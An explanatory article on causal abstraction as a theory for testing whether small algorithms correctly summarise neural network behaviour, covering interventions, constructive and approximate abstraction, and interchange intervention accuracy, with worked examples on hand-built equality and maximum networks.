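# Causal abstraction and minimal explanations of neural network behaviour

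## Neural networks as causal models

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model correctly describes a complicated one. Researchers use it to test whether an artificial neural network with thousands or billions of internal numbers produces some behaviour by way of a short algorithm, with perhaps two or three variables between input and output. The network is the low-level model and the algorithm is the high-level model. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which aims to reverse-engineer trained networks into procedures a person can follow. An explanation of a network's behaviour can fail because it is too big to be useful, or because it is false of the network, even if it is short and appealing.

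### Inside a network

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its activations, and each position that holds an activation is called a neuron, or unit. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, so only the activations differ from one input to the next.

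Most language models are transformers, which process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token's position has a residual stream, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer adds its output to the stream, and after the last layer the network converts the stream into a prediction, such as the next word.

Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one position gives a weight to each of the other positions it can attend to, collects information from their streams in proportion to those weights, and adds the result to the stream at its own position. Each head works in a small subspace of the stream, along a few of its many directions. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, compare the stream to an addressable memory that the heads read from and write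 to.

### Variables, mechanisms, interventions

A causal model consists of variables, each with a range of possible values, and a mechanism for each variable, which is a function that determines its value from the values of other variables, called its parents. To run the model, we set the inputs and compute the other variables in order, parents first. An intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a chosen value. The variables downstream are then recomputed, while those upstream keep their values. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines causal models this way and leaves out probability, because a network with fixed weights always produces the same activations for the same input.

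An algorithm, such as one that solves the hierarchical equality task, can also be treated as a causal model. The psychologist David Premack introduced this task in 1983. It presents two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and no if they match in only one. The answer is therefore yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). Psychologists have used the task to test abstract thought because it requires recognising a relation between relations. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees pass, while pigeons and other primates have not shown that they can. Two-year-olds can do it with some symbolic help.

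The obvious algorithm has two steps:

1. Decide whether the first pair is equal, and whether the second pair is equal.
2. Decide whether those two verdicts agree.

As a causal model, this algorithm has seven variables: four inputs, two true-or-false values (B₁ and B₂) and an output. Other algorithms also work. One computes only B₁ and leaves the rest to the final step. Another carries forward only the identity of the first object and does all the comparing at the end. All of these algorithms get every answer right, so testing inputs and outputs cannot show which one a network uses.

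Now for a network. Geiger, Harding and Icard build one by hand with thirteen variables: four inputs x₁ to x₄, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Write a for the absolute difference |x₁ − x₂| and b for |x₃ − x₄|. The first hidden layer applies ReLU to x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁, x₃ − x₄ and x₄ − x₃, so its first two units add up to a and its last two add up to b. The second hidden layer applies ReLU to a − b, b − a, a and b. With the signs that Geiger and colleagues use in the larger network from which this one descends, the output is

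y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b)

where y = 0 means "alike" and anything above zero means "not alike". Try the input (1, 1, 1, 0). The first pair is equal and the second is not, so a = 0, b = 1 and y = 0.01: not alike, which is right. Next, intervene. Hold the last two units of the first hidden layer at zero, the value they take whenever the second pair is equal. Now b = 0, y = 0, and the answer flips to "alike". Force B₂ to "true" in the algorithm and its answer flips in the same way. Roughly speaking, the algorithm is a correct summary of the network if this sort of match holds for every corresponding intervention.

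In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a three-layer network on the same task instead of designing one, with a random vector standing for each object. The network answered perfectly, even on vectors that did not appear in training. Inspecting its weights gives no hint of whether it follows the two-step algorithm.

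### Why the complete account does not explain

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a network is a closed system under complete control, so the usual problem in causal inference, unobserved causes, does not arise. Every variable is observable, every mechanism is a known formula, and an experimenter can set any activation to any value. Geiger, Harding and Icard argue, as many philosophers and cognitive scientists have, that if neuroscientists had such access to a brain, most of the explaining would still be left to do.

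The complete account of a network is one enormous composite function. It predicts any single run perfectly, but only by carrying out the run. Millière and Buckner call such a description useless as an explanation of what the network does in a specific context. An example from *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) illustrates the same problem. When a vase breaks, we can describe the kinetic energy, local stress, fracture toughness and cracks spreading through countless molecules, or we can say that the cat knocked it off the shelf. Both explanations are true, but the first doesn't pick out the differences that mattered to the outcome, so anyone who wants to protect the next vase needs the second.

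In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr called the level at which such selections happen the algorithmic level. It sits between the physical machinery and the record of which outputs go with which inputs. A precise account of how two levels can fit together came much later. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, required two models of one system to agree about the effects of interventions, and used a medical example to show how a summary can fail this requirement. Doctors once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, but trials of diets that raised it gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol combines LDL, which does harm, and HDL, which protects, so raising the total has no definite effect. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern proposed a series of stricter definitions, in which clusters of detailed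 variables become single "macrovariables". Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, dates the formal introduction of causal abstraction to their work. Beckers and Halpern also criticised the 2017 definition, apparently because a convenient choice of probabilities could mask a mismatch between two models, judging by the reply in *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024). Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, applied the idea to neural networks by swapping internal vectors of BERT, an early transformer, between inputs. On large subsets of their data, BERT's behaviour matched the predictions of an algorithm for entailment and negation. The 2021 paper by Geiger and colleagues tied such swaps to Beckers and Halpern's definitions. On a harder set of sentence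 pairs, it found part of the hypothesised algorithm in a BERT-based model that scored 88%, and none of it in an older kind of network that scored 46%.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a separate model, usually a simple one, that learns to predict some property from a layer's activations. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. The appendix to *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* demonstrates this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Given the inputs i, j and k, its three hidden units hold i + j, i + j + k and k, and the output copies the middle unit and ignores the other two. A probe finds i + j in the first unit and k in the third, both without error, which seems to confirm that the network adds i and j first and then adds k. But changing the first unit has no effect on the output. On (1, 2, 3), for example,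 the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6 even when the first unit is set to 100.

Millière and Buckner use block letters thrown into a pond to illustrate the difference between carrying information and representing it. A good enough instrument could recover the word from the ripples, but nobody would say the pond represents the word. They and Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the same test for when part of a system represents something: the part must carry the information, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the part to get things wrong. Probes test only the first condition. In the notation of causal inference, a probe estimates p(y | x), the distribution of y when we observe x, while an intervention estimates p(y | do(x)), the distribution of y when we set x. Interventions are often expensive or unethical in other sciences, but in a neural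 network they take only one more run.

The gap also appears in trained networks, in both directions. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens that cover the objects, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them flipped the answer, although probes recovered little about the count. The study cautions that an effect alone does not show whether a token carries the count itself or some intermediate signal. A probe can also decode information accurately without helping to locate where it affects the output. In Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that probes given a layer's full activations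 performed at ceiling in every layer, while intervening on a single layer had the largest effect at layer 5.

Some of what a probe finds does drive the model's behaviour, but the probe's weights do not show which part. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations into separate features and compared the ones a probe relied on with the ones the model relied on. Deleting the features that both used flipped the model's output far more often than deleting an equal number of random features or features that only the probe used.

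### Four ways to be small

"Small" has at least four meanings in this literature, and the thirteen-variable network gets a separate count under each.

One can count the components that an explanation keeps. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that accounts for a behaviour without the rest. If the inputs are only ever 0 or 1, the two second-layer units that hold a and b are unnecessary, because |a − b| alone gives the right answer. Removing any of the other six hidden units makes some answer wrong. In the terms of *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, each of the six is necessary (the behaviour disappears without it) and the six together are sufficient (they produce the behaviour on their own). Finding these units does not show what they compute. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding a minimal subset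 and interpreting it as an algorithm as two distinct phases of research.

One can also count high-level variables. The two-step algorithm has two variables between input and output, while the network has eight hidden units. Ignoring the second hidden layer and merging the first layer's units in pairs reduces the eight units to two variables. But a low count is easy to achieve, because a table of inputs and outputs is itself a causal model with just two variables, the input and the output. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) notes that this table qualifies as an abstraction of the network. No correct model could connect input to output with fewer variables, yet the table contains nothing about how the network works. A variable count is therefore of little use unless the model specifies something about what happens between input and output.

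Variables can also differ in how many dimensions they take up in the network. In the hand-built network, B₁ corresponds to two neurons, but the next layer gives both the same weights, so only their sum matters and a single direction carries the whole effect. In a trained network, a variable may take up more dimensions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how the language model Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, looks for each variable of its hypothesised algorithm in a low-rank subspace, meaning a few directions within a long activation vector. The number of dimensions needed has to be found by experiment. Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained a network on hierarchical equality, allotted each of the two verdicts one, two or eight dimensions in a 16-neuron layer, and swapped those dimensions between inputs. The network's answer matched the algorithm's prediction in 88% of cases with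 one dimension per verdict, 97% with two, and 100% with eight, at which point the two verdicts fill the layer.

Last, a variable can have few or many possible values. B₁ is true or false, while the neurons behind it can hold any non-negative number. Merging values often makes an explanation more apt. *Causal Abstraction* borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo: if a bird has learned to peck at anything red, it is misleading to say that it pecked a target because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked a scarlet one. But merging is safe only if the merged values lead to the same result, which can depend on the inputs. Calling every non-zero difference "unequal" is exactly right for the hand-built network when its inputs are 0 or 1. If the inputs can range more widely, so that a = 300 and b = 1, y comes to 1.01. Both pairs are unequal, so the algorithm outputs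 "alike", but the network outputs "not alike".

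## When a small causal model correctly summarises a network

A high-level model that correctly summarises a network must match it under interventions as well as on ordinary inputs. Stating this precisely requires two maps. The first, τ (tau), takes a full state of the network, with a value for every variable, to a full state of the high-level model. The second, ω (omega), takes an intervention on the network to an intervention on the high-level model.

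### Two routes to one answer

Take an intervention I on the network L. We can carry it out, run the network and translate the resulting state with τ. Or we can translate the intervention with ω and run the high-level model H under it. Both routes must end in the same state, for every intervention that ω covers:

τ(Solve(L under I)) = Solve(H under ω(I))

Solve stands for the values that a model's variables take once it has run. The commuting condition requires that solving the network under an intervention I, then translating the result into high-level variables, gives the same values as solving the high-level model under the matching intervention ω(I). In the hand-built equality network, I held the last two units of the first hidden layer at zero, and ω(I) set B₂ to true. On the input (1, 1, 1, 0), both models gave the output "alike". Doing nothing also counts as an intervention, so a high-level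 model that gets ordinary outputs wrong fails the condition.

Rubenstein and colleagues introduced the condition under the name exact transformation. Their version compares probability distributions, while the version for neural networks compares single states. Theirs also puts two requirements on ω. First, every intervention on the high-level model must have at least one counterpart in the low-level model, which rules out high-level interventions that nothing could carry out. Second, if one low-level intervention extends another, its translation must extend the other's translation. In a room with two light bulbs, for example, removing both extends removing one, because someone who has removed one can remove the other without putting anything back. Exact transformations can also be composed, so summarising a summary in this way gives a valid summary of the original model.

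### Closing the loopholes

As it stands, the condition is too easy to satisfy. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) take two unrelated models, allow no intervention except doing nothing, give all the probability to one input, and map every state of either model to the single state in which the other ends up. The two routes then agree trivially, and each model is an exact transformation of the other. Requiring agreement for every probability distribution over inputs rules out this construction.

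Restricting the allowed interventions can hide a difference in causal structure. Suppose X₂ copies X₁ in model A, while the two variables are independent in model B. In A we may set only X₁, and in B we may only set both variables at once, to the same value. If ω, which maps interventions in A to interventions in B, turns "set X₁ to 1" into "set both to 1", and does the same for other values, the models agree on the result of every allowed intervention. Each then qualifies as a summary of the other, although X₁ causes X₂ only in A.

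A free choice of ω can hide a real difference, so Beckers and Halpern derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention translates into the high-level intervention that leaves exactly the same high-level states possible. If no such high-level intervention exists, the low-level one has no translation. They also require τ to reach every high-level state, because otherwise the high-level model could contain detail that the low-level model lacks. Their definition of strong abstraction drops the hand-picked list of allowed interventions. The high-level model must then support every intervention on its own variables, and the condition must hold for every low-level intervention that has a translation.

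Constructive abstraction is the strictest notion in their series and the one that interpretability research builds on. It adds an alignment, which sorts the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, with one group for each high-level variable and a leftover group for variables that the summary ignores. The alignment also gives a rule for computing each high-level variable's value from its group. These groups and rules determine τ and ω.

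Beckers and Halpern give the example of an election in which a model of 99 voters is simplified to three groups of 33, with one variable for each group's number of yes votes. Setting every vote in a group corresponds to setting that group's total, but setting a single vote has no counterpart because the total still depends on the other 32. Similarly, overwriting only half the neurons in a group has no counterpart in the high-level model.

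Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few minor technical conditions they did not state, every strong abstraction is constructive, meaning that each high-level variable is determined by its own separate group of low-level variables. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* later described strong abstractions that have no such grouping. Whether these examples refute the conjecture depends on the unstated conditions.

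### Three operations, and the larger of two numbers

Any alignment, however complicated, breaks down into three operations. Marginalisation drops variables. Variable merge bundles several variables into one. Value merge treats several values of a variable as the same value. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, in *Causal Abstraction for Mechanistic Interpretability*, the 2025 version of their 2023 paper, prove this and illustrate it with a network that computes the larger of two positive numbers:

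y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
y₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + y₃)

On the input (5, 3), the hidden units hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. The network works because y₁ + y₂ is the absolute difference between the two inputs, and adding it to their sum gives twice the larger input.

The first step, marginalisation, removes y₃ and makes the output depend directly on the inputs, so that z = ½(y₁ + y₂ + x₁ + x₂). For the input (5, 3), this gives ½(2 + 0 + 5 + 3) = 5, as before.

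Even dropping y₃, which looks harmless, is valid only under some definitions. Suppose we set y₃ to 100 during the run on (5, 3). The network outputs 51, while the reduced model, which has no y₃, still predicts 5. Beckers and Halpern, and an earlier version of the paper by Geiger and colleagues, translate setting a dropped variable into "do nothing" in the reduced model, so this mismatch disqualifies it. The 2025 version of that paper leaves interventions on dropped variables out of ω, so the mismatch doesn't count. This more lenient rule is the only practical one for networks, because under the strict rule a summary could drop only neurons that have no effect on anything it keeps. But under the lenient rule, the condition no longer tests what the dropped neurons do.

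The variable merge then combines y₁ and y₂ into one variable whose value is the pair (y₁, y₂), so no information is lost. On (5, 3) the pair is (2, 0).

The value merge then reduces the pair to a single bit, "x₁ is larger". The output is x₁ if the bit is 1 and x₂ if it is 0. (The paper's rule for the bit is y₁ ≥ 0, but that is always true after a ReLU, so the rule has to be y₁ > 0.) This model is short and gives the right output on every input. Geiger and colleagues state that each of the three steps yields a constructive abstraction of the model before it, so that the one-bit model is a constructive abstraction of the network.

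For the last step, that is a mistake. Run the network on (3, 10). The hidden units hold 0, 7 and 13, and the output is 10. Now overwrite the first two with 2 and 0, their values from the run on (5, 3). The three models respond as follows:

- The network outputs ½(2 + 0 + 13) = 7.5.
- The model with the pair predicts ½(2 + 0 + 3 + 10) = 7.5.
- The one-bit model, with its bit set to "x₁ is larger", predicts 3.

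The same mismatch occurs with other numbers. Let d be the gap in the run that supplies the hidden values, and suppose x₁ was larger in that run. The network then outputs ½(d + x₁ + x₂), while the one-bit model predicts x₁. These agree only if d = x₁ − x₂, in which case the overwriting changed nothing. If x₂ was larger, the same argument holds with x₁ and x₂ exchanged. So the one-bit model predicts the network's output correctly on every input, but incorrectly after every such swap that changes the hidden pair.

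A bit recording which number is larger does not work as the intermediate variable because the network never uses that information. It only adds y₁ and y₂. Replacing (2, 0) with (0, 2) flips the bit but leaves the output unchanged. Merging values by their sum, y₁ + y₂, does work. The high-level model then has one intermediate variable, the gap, and its output is ½(gap + x₁ + x₂). The gap has a continuum of possible values, while the bit has only two.

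A causal model can sometimes reduce a group of neurons to one bit and still predict the network's behaviour correctly. Geiger and colleagues also build a larger network for hierarchical equality, with three possible shapes as inputs and 24 hidden neurons. Four neurons encode whether one pair is equal, four encode whether the other pair is equal, and the alignment drops the remaining 16. With 81 possible inputs, there are 6,561 ways to replace the activations for a given pair with those from a run on any input, and 531,441 ways to replace the activations for both pairs using two separate runs. Their code confirms that the two-step algorithm predicts the result in all of these cases. Different shapes produce different activations, but within this set of inputs every "unequal" activation has the same effect on the answer.

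### Right for which inputs, and under which interventions?

The one-bit model would pass if we allowed interventions only on the inputs. Whether a summary is correct therefore depends on which interventions we let ω cover and on the range of inputs.

The LessWrong post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* raises the objection that a summary can make correct predictions and still name the wrong cause. Its low-level model has two inputs, X₁ and X₂. X₁ determines the output through an intermediate variable, X₃, and X₂ has no effect. The only inputs allowed are (0, 0) and (1, 1), so X₁ and X₂ always match. The proposed summary is a chain of three variables, aligned in order with X₂, X₃ and the output. On the allowed inputs, all its predictions are correct, including those about setting the middle variable, but it wrongly treats X₂ as the cause. On the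 excluded input (1, 0), it predicts 0, while the low-level model gives 1.

In the comments, one reader replied that any causal model needs assumptions about its inputs. For any summary that passes on a given set of inputs, one can build another low-level model that behaves identically on that set and differently on a new input. Another reader suggested adding the condition that the summary holds "when x₁ = x₂". The post's author accepted that this would make the predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation a good one. That seems right. The puzzle arises because the test never varies the two inputs separately. Stating the condition shows which inputs the test covered, but not which of the two perfectly correlated inputs the output depends on.

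In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) recast exact transformations, constructive abstractions and several related notions in category theory, the mathematics of how processes compose. They note that researchers have not agreed on which notion suits which purpose, and they propose a stronger form of constructive abstraction. The usual condition compares what the two models do as wholes after an intervention. Theirs also requires each mechanism of the high-level model to correspond to its own assembly of low-level mechanisms. This would seem to exclude the puzzle's summary, because no low-level mechanism leads from X₂ to X₃. It is not yet known how often real examples meet the stronger standard.

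### Variables that share neurons

Requiring non-overlapping groups is restrictive. Beckers and Halpern imagine a grid of 100 by 100 pixels, each black or white, summarised by two variables, the number of black pixels in the upper half and the number in the left half. Both counts include the top-left quarter. Turning the whole upper half black therefore gives the left half at least 2,500 black pixels, so the two variables cannot be set independently.

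High-level variables in neural networks often share neurons in a similar way, but there a change of coordinates may separate them. Geiger and colleagues show how with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 0 or 1, and its two hidden neurons hold the input vector rotated by 20 degrees:

y₁ = 0.94x₁ + 0.34x₂
y₂ = −0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

The output unit undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered numbers and gives 1 if the total is 2. Each neuron mixes both inputs, so neither neuron can stand for x₁ alone. For example, the neurons hold 0.34 and 0.94 on (0, 1), and 0.94 and −0.34 on (1, 0). If we try to change x₁ to 1 in the run on (0, 1) by copying in the first neuron's value from the run on (1, 0), the total comes to 1.77. The output stays at 0, although "and" should now give 1.

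Next, we undo the rotation before intervening. In the new coordinates, the hidden state on (0, 1) is (0, 1). We change the first coordinate to 1 and rotate again, which sets the neurons to 1.28 and 0.60. The total is 2 and the output is 1. Intervening on a single high-level variable required changing both neurons.

Re-describing a model through an invertible function in this way is called a bijective translation. It loses no information, because the function has an inverse, and Geiger and colleagues prove that the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. When variables overlap, they therefore translate the network into new coordinates and then look for a constructive abstraction of the translated network. We knew the angle in this example, but we would have to search for it in a trained network. The definition also allows any invertible function, however contorted,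 which causes other problems.

There is a further catch. Seen from the original neurons, setting a rotated coordinate is an unusual kind of intervention. It doesn't hold a neuron at a constant. It takes whatever the neurons would have computed, rotates the result, overwrites one coordinate and rotates back. If we allow interventions that rewrite mechanisms like this, we have allowed almost anything, including replacing the network with a different one. Geiger and colleagues therefore ask which of these operations still deserve the description "setting a variable", and they pick out two properties of ordinary interventions:

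- Interventions on different variables give the same result in either order.
- When two interventions target the same variable, the later one wipes out the earlier one.

Together, these properties express a kind of modularity, in which we can intervene on each variable separately without disturbing interventions on the others. Geiger and colleagues use the term "intervention algebra" for a class of operations that combine by the same two rules as ordinary interventions. They prove that such operations amount to ordinary interventions on some set of variables, though perhaps not the variables we started with.

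The digits of a number are a good example. Take a variable that holds 4,725. Setting the tens digit to 9 and the hundreds digit to 1 gives 4,195 in either order. Setting the tens digit to 9 and then to 3 gives 4,735, the same as setting it to 3 alone. So the digits behave as separate variables even though the model stores only one number. Flipping a bit fails the test, because flipping twice restores the original value instead of having the same effect as the last flip alone. Adding a fixed amount twice fails too, because both additions count.

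Interventions along directions in a layer can also interfere with each other. Suppose each intervention shifts the activations along its own direction until their projection onto that direction reaches a chosen value. If two directions are not perpendicular, the second shift changes the value set by the first, so the result depends on their order. Rotations avoid this because they keep the axes perpendicular.

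### Nearly correct summaries

So far, a causal model has either summarised a network exactly or failed to. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, argue that high-level models in science are generally only approximately right. One of their examples is an earlier study of the equatorial Pacific, which reduced detailed maps of wind and sea temperature to one variable each. One value of the temperature variable matched El Niño, but the small model's predictions were only close to the actual outcomes.

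The basic measure of approximation follows from the commuting condition. It is the largest distance between the end states of the two routes, across all inputs and interventions. If this distance is at most α, the high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction, and α = 0 gives exact abstraction.

Geiger and colleagues use a more flexible definition that involves three choices. A similarity function scores how well the two end states agree. A probability distribution determines how often each intervention comes up. A summary statistic, such as the mean or the maximum, condenses the scores into one number. In interchange intervention accuracy, for example, the similarity function checks whether the outputs match exactly, the distribution is over swaps of internal values between inputs, and the summary statistic is the mean.

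In their addition example, the low-level model adds whole numbers, while the high-level model uses only multiples of ten, so it rounds each number down before adding. For 12 + 25 it predicts 30, which matches the true sum, 37, rounded down. For 17 + 25 it also predicts 30, but the true sum, 42, rounds down to 40. The error is 10 when adding the last digits produces a carry and 0 otherwise. A carry occurs in 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits, so the average error is 4.5, although no single sum has that error. The worst-case error is 10.

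These choices can determine whether a small model counts as a correct summary of the network. One example is the earlier one-bit model of the maximum, with all inputs drawn at random between 0 and 1.

| Interventions | Similarity function | Statistic | Score of the one-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the inputs only | Size of the error in the output | Mean or maximum | 0 (perfect) |
| Swapping the hidden pair between runs | Size of the error in the output | Mean | 0.23 |
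| Swapping the hidden pair between runs | Size of the error in the output | Maximum | 1 (as bad as possible) |
| Swapping the hidden pair between runs | Exact match of the output | Mean | 0% correct |

All four rows describe the same network and the same summary. A score for an approximate abstraction means very little until we know all three choices behind it.

Beckers and colleagues give reasons not to judge an abstraction only by its worst-case error. Abstractions are often meant to leave out rare conditions, as the ideal gas law does when it covers only gases in equilibrium. There are also usually many ways to carry out one high-level intervention. For example, we could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but we wouldn't judge a thermostat by that case. So they also define a measure that weights each low-level intervention by how likely it is to be the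 one that implements a given high-level intervention. This measure averages over low-level interventions and inputs, but still takes the worst case over high-level interventions. A related measure ignores small errors and gives the probability of an error larger than some threshold.

For neural networks, average accuracy is the natural choice if the aim is to explain typical behaviour. But an average of 95% could mean that errors are scattered across all kinds of input, or that the high-level model fails completely on one kind that makes up 5% of inputs. These cases call for different responses, because in the second the high-level model is wrong about something specific. A worst-case score, or separate averages for different kinds of input, would reveal the error.

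The error bound also depends on whether we simplify the high-level model or the network. Suppose a high-level model is an exact abstraction of the network, and we replace it with a slightly simpler one whose predictions are always within α of its own. Beckers and colleagues prove that the simpler model is then an α-approximate abstraction of the network. If we simplify the network first and then find an exact abstraction of the simplified network, the bound becomes kα, where k measures how much τ can magnify a difference between two low-level states. Because k can be large, the resulting high-level model may be badly wrong about the original network even if the simplified network keeps every activation close to its original value.

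## Swapping internal values between inputs

A neuron can hold infinitely many values, and the commuting condition alone doesn't specify which to test. Many of these values never occur in an ordinary run and have no meaning in the high-level model. Interchange interventions avoid this problem by using only values that the network produces. We run the network on one input (the source), copy part of its internal state, and paste it into a run on another input (the base). We then make the matching swap in the high-level model and compare the two models' outputs.

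The source input also determines what the copied activations represent. If its first pair is unequal, the two-step algorithm for hierarchical equality sets B₁ to false, so the activations represent "false". The experimenter only has to choose which neurons correspond to which variable. Geiger and colleagues note that this can fail because two inputs may produce the same activations in the chosen neurons but different values of the variable, in which case the hypothesis is wrong for those neurons. Swaps also can't reveal the effect of an activation that is the same on every input, even though setting it to a new value might change the output a great deal.

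### One swap, worked through

The hand-built equality network computes y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99a − 0.99b), where a and b are the differences within the first and second pairs.

- On the base, (1, 1, 1, 0), only the first pair is equal. So a = 0, b = 1 and y = 0.01, which means "not alike".
- On the source, (1, 0, 1, 1), only the second pair is equal. So a = 1, b = 0 and y = 0.01, again "not alike".

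The first two hidden units, which we aligned with B₁, are 0 and 0 on the base input and 1 and 0 on the source input. We paste the source values into the base run and let the later layers recompute. Now a = 1, b is still 1, and y = ReLU(0 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0, so the network outputs "alike". In the algorithm, B₁ changes to false while B₂ stays false. Both are now false, so the algorithm also outputs "alike", and the swap succeeds.

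Neither input gets the answer "alike" on its own, so the swap can't have worked by copying the source's final answer. The copied units must hold information that the network still combines with the second pair.

### The score and its baseline

One success proves little, so researchers run many swaps and report the share that succeed. For a set D of base–source pairs (b, s) and a high-level variable X, the interchange intervention accuracy is

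IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[ L(b, with X's neurons copied from s) = H(b, with X copied from s) ]

where L and H stand for the outputs of the network and the high-level model, the sum runs over all pairs in D, and 1[…] is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If every input serves only as its own source, the swaps change nothing and IIA is simply the share of inputs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

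The inputs (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1, 0) form a batch of four. Any of them can be the base and any can be the source, which gives 16 swaps. With B₁ aligned to the first two hidden units, all 16 succeed, so IIA is 100%.

If we had aligned B₁ with a neuron that feeds into nothing, the swap would have no effect, and the network would give its usual answer for the base. The algorithm predicts this same answer whenever the source and the base have the same value of B₁, as they do in 8 of the 16 swaps. The neuron would therefore score 50% even though it plays no role in the computation.

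This baseline is p² + (1 − p)², where p is the share of inputs in which the two objects of the first pair are equal. If objects are drawn at random from three shapes, p is one third and the baseline is 56%. If p is only a tenth, the baseline is 82%. An IIA of 85% would be far above the first baseline but barely above the second, so an IIA score is hard to interpret without its baseline.

A partly wrong alignment can look correct on a small batch of inputs. Suppose we align B₁ with only the first hidden unit, which holds ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and so is positive only when x₁ > x₂. In the batch of four, every unequal first pair is (1, 0), so this unit alone distinguishes equal from unequal first pairs. But across all sixteen inputs made of zeros and ones, some sources have (0, 1) as their first pair, and the unit then holds 0, just as it does for an equal pair.

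| Neurons aligned with B₁ | IIA, batch of four | IIA, all sixteen inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Both first-pair units | 100% | 100% |
| First unit only | 100% | 69% |
| A neuron that feeds into nothing | 50% | 50% |

No swap of B₁ within the batch of four can distinguish the right alignment from the half-right one. Swaps between permitted inputs also fail to reveal the error in the earlier puzzle, where X₁ and X₂ always match and the summary attributes the output to the wrong one. Swapping the summary's middle variable between the two permitted inputs gives an IIA of 100%. When all four combinations are permitted, IIA falls to 50% because the network's output follows the source's X₁ while the summary's prediction follows the source's X₂.

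The reader who wanted that summary to state its condition, x₁ = x₂, also made a more general point. Networks sometimes learn mechanisms that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on adversarial ones, so requiring explanations to hold for every input would rule out explanations of typical behaviour. Stating the condition is reasonable, but it requires knowing where the explanation applies. We can check every input when there are only sixteen, but nobody can do this for a language model, so its IIA always describes a sample that someone chose.

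### Several sources, paths and scrubbing

Each swap so far used one source. A multi-source swap sets several variables, each from its own source. On the base (1, 1, 1, 1), for example, we could take B₁ from an input with an unequal first pair and B₂ from an input with an unequal second pair. Both models should then output "alike", although neither verdict comes from the base. In a recursive swap, the copied value comes from a run in which we already intervened.

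Path patching is a recursive swap that isolates the effect of one component, the sender, on another, the receiver. It takes two runs on the base:

1. Set the sender to its source value, hold any components that could carry the effect by another route at their base values, and record the value that the receiver takes.
2. Restore the sender, set the receiver to the recorded value, and read the output.

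In the equality network, if the sender is the two first-pair units and the base and source are the same as before, a rises from 0 to 1. One second-layer unit holds ReLU(b − a), which drops from 1 to 0. Changing this unit alone gives y = ReLU(0 − 0.99) = 0 and flips the answer to "alike". Another second-layer unit holds a itself, and changing it alone gives y = ReLU(1 − 0.99 − 0.99) = 0, which also flips the answer. Each path lowers y by 0.01, but the full swap, which uses both paths, also lowers y by 0.01, so adding the separate effects would count the change twice.

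Activation patching is the more common name for a swap of this kind. Geiger and colleagues propose treating it as a synonym for interchange intervention, though some researchers also use it for ablations. Often researchers have no algorithm to predict the result. They measure how far a patch moves the output and credit the component with that amount. In causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, this quantity is called the indirect effect, meaning the part of the input's influence that passes through the component. If a set of neurons carries all the influence, the chain from input to neurons to output is a correct high-level model, but we learn almost nothing from it about what the neurons compute.

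Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) rederive the patching effect from mediation analysis in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* and find that it includes interaction effects between components as well as the effect through the patched component. The two paths in the equality network interact, since the effect of changing either one depends on whether the other has changed.

Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, intervenes on every connection in the network at once. The hypothesis states which connections matter. The others receive values from randomly chosen inputs, while those that matter receive values from inputs chosen at random from the ones that give the relevant high-level variable the same value as the base does. For the base (1, 1, 1, 0), the first-pair units might get their values from an input that begins (0, 0), and the second-pair units from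 one that ends (0, 1). The network should still answer "not alike", and it does.

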